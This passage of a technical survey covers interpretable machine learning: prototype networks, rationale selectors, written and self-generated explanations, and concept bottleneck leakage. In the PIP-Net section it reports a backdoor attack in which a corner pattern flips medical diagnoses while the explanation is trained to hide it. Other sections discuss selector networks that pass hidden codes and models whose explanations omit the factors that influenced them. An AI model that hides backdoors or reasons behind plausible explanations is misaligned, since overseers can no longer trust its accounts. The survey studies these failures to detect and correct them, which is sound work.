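Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between these ratings and ProtoPNet's scores, but with so few participants, they could have missed a moderate one.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised this design because people disagree about what points on a rating scale mean, and because the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around a match can include areas the prototype barely responded to. Davoodi et al. instead outlined the strongly activated area and asked simpler questions. Annotators saw two matches from different methods and chose the one whose prototype and matched area were more alike, or answered "both" or "none".

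| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable on their own | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |

TesNet, a later network related to ProtoPNet, had the best results on both questions. Its prototypes nearly always showed a recognisable part of the subject, but annotators accepted fewer than half of its matches. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the correlation in HIVE because it comes from 1,984 comparisons over three datasets and does not depend on a rating scale.

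The same researchers found that people could predict ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time from its ten strongest matches. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could mostly add up the evidence without judging whether the prototypes resembled the image. The result shows that the last layer is easy to follow. It also applies only to images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full network. For ProtoPool, a version that shares prototypes between classes, this was true of only 12% of decisions on birds.

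An explanation that shows only the strongest matches can mislead, even if those matches are accurate. In the toy network, suppose an image matches the duck's foot at 4.6, the duck's bill at 0.5 and both finch prototypes at 3.5. The strongest match is to a waterbird, but with the negative weights at zero, the network predicts "landbird" because its total score is 7.0, against 5.1 for "waterbird". *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a similar example and argues that an explanation should come with a formal guarantee that it is enough to determine the class. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends this work to other prototype designs.

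### Designs that try to close the gap

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make the network's idea of similarity closer to a person's. It has no distances to stored patches. At each location in the image, the network divides a total of 1 among all its prototypes, so that they compete to describe the patch. It keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image, sₖ, and computes the score for class c as

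score = Σ w_{c,k} sₖ, with every weight w_{c,k} ≥ 0

A prototype can therefore only add evidence for a class. A version for chest X-rays in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) has 768 prototypes.

The main change is in pretraining, where the algorithm makes two altered copies of each image and compares the shares z′ and z″ that corresponding patches receive. An alignment loss, −log(z′ · z″), is low when both copies activate the same prototype. With two prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71. Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also keep the alignment loss low, so another loss encourages the network to use all its prototypes.

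This needs no labels, but someone chooses how to alter the copies. If the copies differ in brightness, training pushes the network to treat light and dark versions of a patch as alike. The losses cannot ensure that a prototype corresponds to anything a person would recognise. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net's users often encounter prototypes with no clear meaning, and proposes letting users correct them interactively.

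PIP-Net has no projection stage, so the car experiment does not apply to it directly. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked it by fine-tuning networks that diagnose skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small pattern in the corner of an image would reverse the diagnosis. This worked about 85% of the time. In one version, they also trained the network to keep its explanation close to the one for the unaltered image, which hid the pattern's role. The attack requires control over training, but it shows that PIP-Net's design does not guarantee that the explanation it shows will reveal what changed the answer.

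Work in 2026 has continued to adjust the prototypes. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) aims to keep them distinct, since ten near-copies of one head would add little to an explanation. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that are on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best earlier method across five datasets, as measured by two automatic scores designed to approximate human perception. The researchers used these scores because a study with people was impractical. No one has tested whether people would accept more of the network's matches than they did in Davoodi and colleagues' study.

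### Marking a prototype as wrong

The simplest way for a user to correct the network is to disable an unwanted prototype. In 2023, *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reported that people could correct the network this way, and that the prototypes made problems such as stray text in X-rays easy to find. But if training continues after a prototype is disabled, the network may learn the same feature again.

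Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed ProtoPDebug to prevent this. It shows the user each prototype together with the training images that activate it most. If the user marks a match as wrong, the program cuts out the patch and adds it to a list of forbidden ones. The user can also mark good patches to keep. Retraining then minimises

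ProtoPNet loss + λ_f × forgetting loss + λ_r × remembering loss

The forgetting loss penalizes each class by the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any forbidden patch. If a waterbird prototype is at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch of lake, the penalty is 4.6, and moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 reduces this to 0.7. The remembering loss rewards similarity to the good patches.

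The first test used photographs of five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training photographs of three species but to none of the test photographs. Rejecting three patches, one for each colour, brought ProtoPDebug up to the performance of a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. An earlier method penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. With three marked images, it did not improve on the uncorrected network, and it did not reach that level of performance even when every training image was marked. Rejecting one patch can have more effect than marking one image because the rejection applies to every image in which the square appears.

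Real shortcuts were harder to remove. Bontempelli and colleagues chose 20 species for which ProtoPNet depended heavily on the background and corrected the five worst. After two rounds of feedback, the average F1 score for those five rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. For one species, the network stopped using tree branches and began using a chain, which the user then had to reject. Tao and Shokri identified this weakness in penalties on wrong reasons, though repeated inspection gives the user a chance to catch each replacement.

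The largest gain was in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where the test images came from different collections. Three rounds of feedback raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. The marks covered only obvious errors, such as prototypes that responded to areas outside the body, so making them did not require a radiologist. The corrected network was still far from reliable, and Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that an expert could improve it by marking which parts of the lungs matter.

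In all these experiments, they turned off the projection stage because it pulled prototypes towards the shortcuts. The corrected prototypes were therefore not exact copies of training patches, and users had to judge them by the images that activated them. This works when the shortcut is a coloured square or a tree branch, which is visible in the patches. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, the patches showed ordinary parts of birds, so a user would have had no reason to reject the prototypes.

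## Networks that select or write their reasons

A matched patch can look right to a person even when the network has matched it on a feature the person can't see. Removing most of the input before making a prediction limits what the prediction can depend on. One network selects a small part of the input, called the rationale, and a second network predicts the answer from that part alone. Ji and colleagues treat this as a weighted sum in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Other networks write their reasons as sentences. Written reasons can include information that isn't explicit in any part of the input, but it is harder to ensure that the prediction depends on them.

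### Predicting from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for text and tested it on beer reviews, whose writers had rated appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For each word, a selector network computes the probability of keeping it. A random draw then turns these probabilities into a mask z, with zₜ = 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it does not. The predictor network receives only the kept words and estimates the rating y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two networks train together to minimise the average of

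cost = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term counts the kept words. The λ₂ term counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

Take the review "lovely amber colour but it smells stale", whose writer gave the beer's appearance the top rating, y = 1. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, some possible selections cost:

| Kept words | Predicted rating | Squared error | Words | Breaks | Cost |
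|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.9 | 0.01 | 7 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "lovely amber colour" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| "lovely", "colour" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 0.09 |
| "smells stale" | 0.3 | 0.49 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |

Ordinary training cannot adjust the selector directly, because keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice that a tiny change in a weight usually leaves as it was. Lei and colleagues adjust the probabilities instead. They draw a few masks for each review and average

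cost(z) × gradient of log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z. Suppose the selector keeps a certain word with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.1 with the word and 0.3 without it. A draw that keeps the word gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and a draw that drops it gives 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The average is −0.2, which is the true slope of the expected cost (0.1 − 0.3), so training raises the probability. But the two draws have opposite signs, so an estimate from a few draws is very noisy.

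Most later systems use a method called Gumbel-Softmax, described in *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026). It adds random noise to the scores for keeping and dropping a word, then converts them into a number between 0 and 1. The predictor receives this number rounded to 0 or 1, but the algorithm computes the gradient as if there had been no rounding. This makes the gradient approximate but much less noisy.

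Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, with ratings as the only labels. They tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words were in the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier. For palate, the figures were 80.2%, 65.3% and 24.9%. This measure is lenient, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct. They also chose training reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. A beer that looks good usually smells good too, so the ratings in the full dataset do little to help the selector learn which sentences are about appearance and which are about smell.

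### When the choice of words carries the answer

The predictor cannot use a word it never receives. But the selector reads the whole review, so its choice of words can pass on information from the rest of the text.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example. Suppose the selector can work out the rating by itself. It could keep only the last word of every review with a high rating and only the first word of every review with a low one. The predictor then needs only the position of the kept word. In the toy review, the selector keeps "stale" and the predictor outputs 1. The error is zero, and the penalty for one word and one break is 0.03, half the penalty for "lovely amber colour". The loss is therefore lower for this code than for the real reason. A code could also use punctuation, such as full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. Researchers call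 this failure degeneration.

The same paper adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the words that the selector left out. The selector pays a penalty unless this network does clearly worse than the predictor:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − third network's loss + h, 0)

Suppose h = 0.5, the selector keeps only "stale", and the predictor's loss is 0.1. The remaining words still describe the colour, so the third network's loss is also 0.1 and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector keeps "lovely amber colour" instead, the third network's loss might rise to 0.7, which would reduce the penalty to zero. Selections with the desired properties provably minimise the full loss, but training may not find that minimum.

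Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that the selector can create misleading correlations even if the dataset has none. In one experiment, they trained a selector solely to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while one trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little real sentiment. However, the predictor trained on fragments did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised them instead of learning a correlation created by the selector.

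Liu and colleagues address this by training an attacker, a network that looks for words in a negative review that make the predictor answer "positive". If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can find one in a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50:50 answer on the attacker's words. The attacker may also select real praise from a negative review. They argue that the predictor will still learn to recognise praise because it is more common in positive reviews.

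The F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100, measured how well the selected words overlapped with words that people had marked. The attacker raised it from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service, though in one setting the gain was under one point. Each text experiment used a single random seed. On hotel service, the original system was 97.5% accurate despite its poor overlap, so its accuracy did not reveal this problem.

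Another remedy, FR, makes the selector and predictor read text with the same network, which makes a private code between them less likely. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) selects the parts of the input that the network's weights can use, instead of choosing words by how well they predict the label.

### Training with and without marked words

If people have marked the right words in the training data, the selector can learn directly from those marks. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The largest is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

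DeYoung and colleagues trained the 2016 design twice on each dataset, once with task labels alone and once with an extra loss that compared the selected words with the marked ones. The table gives accuracy for the commonsense questions and F1 for the other tasks. Overlap is also an F1 score, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Task score without marks | Task score with marks | Overlap without marks | Overlap with marks |
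|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.379 | 0.692 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.234 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.456 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| Film reviews | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

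The marks improved overlap on four datasets but barely changed any task score. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the overlap scores of zero on MultiRC and CoS-E without marks to a breakdown of the noisy training method. The marks did not help on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, whose documents average more than 3,500 tokens.

Training the selector on the marks first and then training a predictor worked much better on FEVER. A system trained this way, using two BERT models, reached an overlap of 0.812 and a task score of 0.877. Part of the gain probably comes from BERT, which the researchers could not run in the 2016 design on the larger datasets.

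Overlap measures plausibility. For faithfulness, ERASER introduced two scores based on the model's confidence in its answer:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the rationale

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

If confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for the selector networks because they considered those networks faithful by construction. The predictor is faithful because it uses only the words it receives, but the whole system is not if the selector has already computed the answer from other words.

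A good sufficiency score is also a poor guide to whether a rationale is useful for training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that human rationales with good scores were not easier for models to identify and did not reliably improve classification. Training on human rationales can still change a model's explanations greatly. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a loss on attention weights raised their overlap with human rationales from 0.019 to 0.572, with little effect on accuracy.

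Dai and Goebel object to judging selectors by their agreement with people. If a hospital's name predicts cancer in a biased set of radiology reports, a selector that picks the name correctly exposes what the model relies on, but scores low on agreement. They prefer to measure accuracy when the predictor can see only a fixed share of the input. This doesn't penalise the selector for revealing a shortcut, but a code between the selector and predictor can also produce high accuracy. Dai and Goebel accept that selectors remain vulnerable to such codes, and Liu and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure because of them.

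Their experiments show how much selection can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, limiting vision transformers to about 15% of each image lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.4% for a large model and from 96.8% to 79.7% for the smallest. On film reviews, where a few words are often enough to determine the answer, a BERT model limited to 10% of the text lost only 0.2 points.

Small models struggle because the selector needs a good predictor to learn which parts matter, while the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. Dai and Goebel therefore trained small models to imitate the selections and answers of a larger one. This raised the smallest vision transformer from 79.7% to 93.6% without human marks. But if the larger model uses a code, the small model can learn it too, so someone has to check the larger model's selections first.

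### Training on written explanations

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) trains a network to explain bird classifications in sentences. The training data are the CUB photographs with five human-written sentences each, almost 59,000 sentences in total. The network receives the predicted species and features of the photograph. One part of the loss trains it to predict each word of the human sentence. For another part, the network generates a sentence by sampling, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability that this classifier assigns to the correct species.

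The second part discourages sentences such as "this is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species. A sentence that mentions a western grebe's red eye is more useful. But the classifier that supplied the reward identified the species from new human sentences only 22% of the time. People had written the sentences to describe the birds, not to explain how to identify them.

Hendricks and colleagues explicitly aimed to justify the network's answer with fitting evidence from the image, not to explain how the network reached it. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a separate model to check that the features mentioned in the sentence appear in the image. This can catch a sentence that mentions a red eye missing from the image, but not one that mentions a visible red eye the classifier ignored.

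e-SNLI provides sentences that people wrote as explanations. Camburu and colleagues took 570,000 sentence pairs with existing labels and hired 6,325 online workers to mark the important words and then explain the label. One pair describes an adult who holds a stick and an adult who walks away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by pointing out that holding a stick requires hands. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. After replacing explanations that followed empty templates, the researchers estimated an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs where one sentence implies the other.

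They trained two kinds of network on these explanations. One predicts the label first and then writes an explanation for it, with the loss

α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

A network that predicted the label before writing an explanation had an accuracy of 83.96%, almost the same as the 84.01% of a network trained only on labels. But when researchers checked its explanations for the 80 correct answers among the first 100 test pairs, only 34.68% were right. A second network wrote the explanation first, and a separate classifier then predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but 64.27% of explanations were right. The order may not account for the whole difference, since the researchers chose the first network's settings for label accuracy and the second's for the quality of its text.

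When a network writes its explanation first, the label depends on the explanation, as in a selector network. A classifier that saw only the human explanations recovered 96.83% of the labels, partly because people explain contradictions and implications in different words. A network could therefore fail in the same way as a selector network, by guessing the label from a shortcut and writing an explanation in the matching style.

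However, networks cannot easily produce good explanations from shortcuts. When Camburu and colleagues showed a network only the second sentence of each pair, it got 66 of 100 labels right but gave fewer than 7 correct explanations. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the network used both sentences, but it does not show that the network reasoned as the explanation describes.

Newer systems use one language model to write the label and then the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds information about important words to help the model write. Training on explanations does not necessarily improve the answers. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways to do this, and only one, which calculates separate losses for the label and the explanation, consistently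 beat training on labels alone.

### Training a language model to describe its own computation

Since human explanations contain no information about what a network computed, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the correct answers from experiments on the network. They first published this work in November 2025. It uses three kinds of question:

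| Question | Source of the correct answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs activate an internal feature? | Existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | "City names", for a feature active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris |
| How does the output change if we replace some internal values? | Copying values from one run of the model into another | Values from "Rome is the capital of", copied into a run on "Paris is the capital of", may change the answer to Italy |
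| How does the output change if we remove part of the input? | Running the model with and without that part | The answer to a multiple-choice question may change when "Hint: B" disappears |

If q is a question and E is the answer from the experiment, the training loss is

−log p(E | q)

This is ordinary language-model training on a new kind of text. For questions about features, the model receives the list of numbers that represents the feature in place of a word. The researchers train a copy of the model and leave the original unchanged, so "self-explanation" here means that the trained copy describes the original.

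The feature-description experiments compared several explainers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The first score in the table is another language model's rating of how closely a description matches the existing one. The second score measures how well another model can predict Llama's real activity from a description of its full internal state. Such states never appeared in training.

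| Explainer | Match on new features (0–100) | Prediction of full internal states (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

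Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on these and two related measures when trained on 1,024 features per layer, about 32,000 in total. This was only 0.8% of the available features, and the scores in the table come from a much larger training set. Qwen3-8B, whose final scores were lower, reached 24% to 66% of them with the same amount of data.

For the other two kinds of question, the model being explained was Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of it predicted the exact result of replacing internal values 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about removing hints, they scored 83.4% and 58.1%. Although it could write fluent text, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour poorly without training, scoring 5.0% on replacing internal values and 8.9% on removing hints. It predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers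 had chosen roughly equal numbers where the hint did and did not change the answer.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can. But Llama-3-8B explained its successor just as well as the successor explained itself. The researchers think explainers do better when their internal representations resemble the target's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the result is therefore a consequence of architecture, not evidence of introspection, because another model first has to translate the target's internal values. Under either interpretation, similar representations are useful to someone who just wants an explainer that needs few resources.

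Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models sometimes noticed when researchers had inserted a concept into the models' internal values. It also cites a test in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) than that of other models. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes experiments in which access to internal values did not help predict a model's behaviour.

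The quality of existing interpretability methods limits what this training can teach. The feature descriptions contain errors, and on new features they predicted real activity slightly less well than the trained explainer's descriptions did (43.3 against 45.1). The explainer can apparently average out random errors, but it will learn any consistent ones. The other two kinds of label record what happened when the researchers changed the model or its input. They are accurate for that experiment, but do not reveal influences that nobody tested. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

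Labels can also become outdated as training changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations followed changes in its behaviour even though the labels stayed fixed. Its experiments used about 14,000 to 25,000 examples per task. Before training, the small models matched the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time.

Answering a direct question about an influence is also easier than mentioning it unprompted. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. But when the models explained their decisions in their own words, they still did not mention the factors that had influenced them.

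## Concept bottlenecks trained on human concept labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts scores for a list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Computing the answer from the explanation is meant to keep the explanation from leaving out the factor that decided the answer, which can happen when a model writes its reasons. People label the concepts in the training data, so each unit has a name from the start, unlike the units of a self-explaining network or the prototypes of ProtoPNet.

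### From image to concepts to answer

Researchers built models of this kind for recognising faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the idea back with a recipe for converting an ordinary network. They resize one of its layers to have one unit for each concept, and add a loss that ties each unit to its concept. The layers up to that point form an encoder g, and the layers after it form a head f:

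ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted answer. Each training example needs a label for every concept and one for the answer. The trained model needs only the input.

If the head is linear, the prediction is a sum of readable contributions. Suppose we give a model with three concepts a photograph of a duck with muddy feet, and a positive total means "waterbird".

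| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | Contribution after correcting "webbed feet" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Flat bill | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Curved claws | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | −0.4 | 3.2 |

The model predicts "landbird". A person who compares the concept scores with the photograph can see that the score for webbed feet is wrong and change it to 1, which changes the prediction to "waterbird". Researchers call this an intervention. It can fix a mistake and show how much the prediction depends on one concept. Interventions only work reliably if the head has no other access to the image. Otherwise, the head might infer webbed feet directly from the image, and the correction might have little effect.

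### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the head to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's predicted scores, so the head can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

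label loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

In joint training, the label loss also changes the encoder. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

They tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify the species in CUB using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error in the grade.

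| Training | X-ray error | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions on the X-rays less accurate, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' error rates were over 6 points higher. Koh and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the trained standard network's internal values to recover the bird attributes. The classifier got 9.3% of attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, so training with concept labels made the concepts easier to read from the network.

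To simulate an expert, the researchers replaced predicted concept scores with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its head had been trained on true values. But a joint model with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will improve its predictions. On X-rays, corrections also helped less with a linear head than with a small three-layer network, and the researchers could not explain why.

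*Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests whether concepts protect a model from shortcuts. In its training images, each bird species appears on its own type of background, and in its test images the backgrounds are shuffled. The standard network got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background a worse predictor of the concept than of the species. The protection depends on the choice of concepts, and it was only partial here, since the joint bottleneck still got nearly half the images wrong.

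### Learning a concept from example images

Labelling every training image with every concept is expensive. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) instead uses a separate set of example images for each concept, so the main dataset needs no concept labels.

Concept whitening first transforms the values in a layer so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset and no two are correlated. It then rotates the layer's axes so that the example images for each concept have the highest possible average value along that concept's axis. The rotation leaves the values uncorrelated, so it doesn't undo the first step. With concept whitening added, a trained network needed only one more pass through the data to match its original accuracy.

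However, the layer also has unnamed axes, and the prediction can use them. A name may also fit its axis poorly. In an early layer, for example, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. Uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 determines its square but is uncorrelated with it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that they could predict each concept from the other concepts' axes.

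### How a concept score leaks

The same problem affects concept bottlenecks. Suppose a joint model has to tell ducks from gulls using only the concept "webbed feet". Both birds have webbed feet, so the concept is useless for this task. But the encoder can give ducks a score of 0.95 and gulls a score of 0.75. Both scores mean "yes", and the head can separate the birds by computing

duck score = 20 × (ĉ − 0.85)

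which is 2 for ducks and −2 for gulls. Scoring gulls at 0.75 instead of 0.95 raises their concept loss from 0.05 to 0.29. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0024 to the total loss. The classifier is perfect, the concept predictions are all correct, and the explanation is wrong.

Leakage also spoils interventions. If a person sees a gull's webbed feet and raises the webbed-feet score from 0.75 to 1, the model's answer changes from "gull", which is correct, to "duck".

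*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that a soft score adds to the hard yes-or-no value:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label y, in bits. If ducks and gulls are equally common, the hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

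In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found this leakage on the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept. For one concept, a head given the true value had an error of 0.80, while the joint model had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single unit therefore carried much more information than its concept. Independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75 for the same concept, which suggests that the label loss caused most of the leakage.

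Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they represent even when the encoder is trained without the label loss. Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always "no". A separate network then used the two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time, compared with an expected 50%. The scores depend on how much each digit looks like a 4 or a 5, so they contain information about its shape.

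### A loss that limits what a score contains

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to predict its concept, but nothing prevents the score from encoding other information too. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

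They add a third term, which penalises a score in proportion to its squared distance from a value that depends only on the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the value is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Random noise on the scores hides small differences. On the unbounded scale that models use before converting a score into a probability, the ducks' 0.95 is 2.94 and the gulls' 0.75 is 1.10. Their squared distances from 3 are about 0.003 and 3.6, so training pushes the gulls' score up towards the ducks' and removes the code.

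Almudévar and colleagues' extra penalty term also gives users a definite value to enter when they intervene on a concept, either 3 or −3. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models had no fixed value for "yes" or "no", because the head received unbounded scores. They used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Almudévar and colleagues object that if a score contains information beyond its concept, the concept alone cannot determine the new score.

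The paper's title is too strong for models that pass only hard values (0 or 1) to the head, because these limit the information in each unit. For example, rounding 0.95 and 0.75 to 1 removes the difference between ducks and gulls.

### Why rounding is not enough

Hard concept values, which are rounded to 0 or 1, can still carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of randomly defined hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

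The attribute labels in CUB are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. Most later work on concept bottlenecks uses these labels. A simple version with three species could look like this:

| Species | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Curved claws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
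| Gull | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each species has its own code of three concept labels. A network that recognises a gull by its head can output the gull's code, 1, 0, 0, even if the bird's feet are underwater. All three outputs then count as correct, rounding them changes nothing, and the classification head can identify the species from them. The network has predicted the species first and the concepts second, the reverse of the intended order.

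*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a common kind of leakage test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains each model. The shuffled labels carry no information about an image or its class, so accuracy above chance reveals leakage. On two sets of small photographs, the hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance, while a model with continuous scores and concepts labelled by a vision-language model stayed almost as accurate as before. But shuffling also destroys the code that links each species to its concepts, so a hard model can pass the test and still use that code to look up the species when it trains on the original class-level labels.

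### Replacing each score with a vector

A short concept list often lacks information that the task needs, and a single number per concept leaves little room for it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept two vectors, one for "yes" and one for "no". The network computes both from the image, along with the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes them:

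concept vector = p × yes vector + (1 − p) × no vector

The head receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. If p = 0.1, the yes vector is (3, 1) and the no vector is (0, 2), the mixture is (0.3, 1.9). A person who knows that the concept is present can set p to 1, so that the head receives (3, 1). During training, the algorithm randomly replaces p with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the head learns to respond to these corrections.

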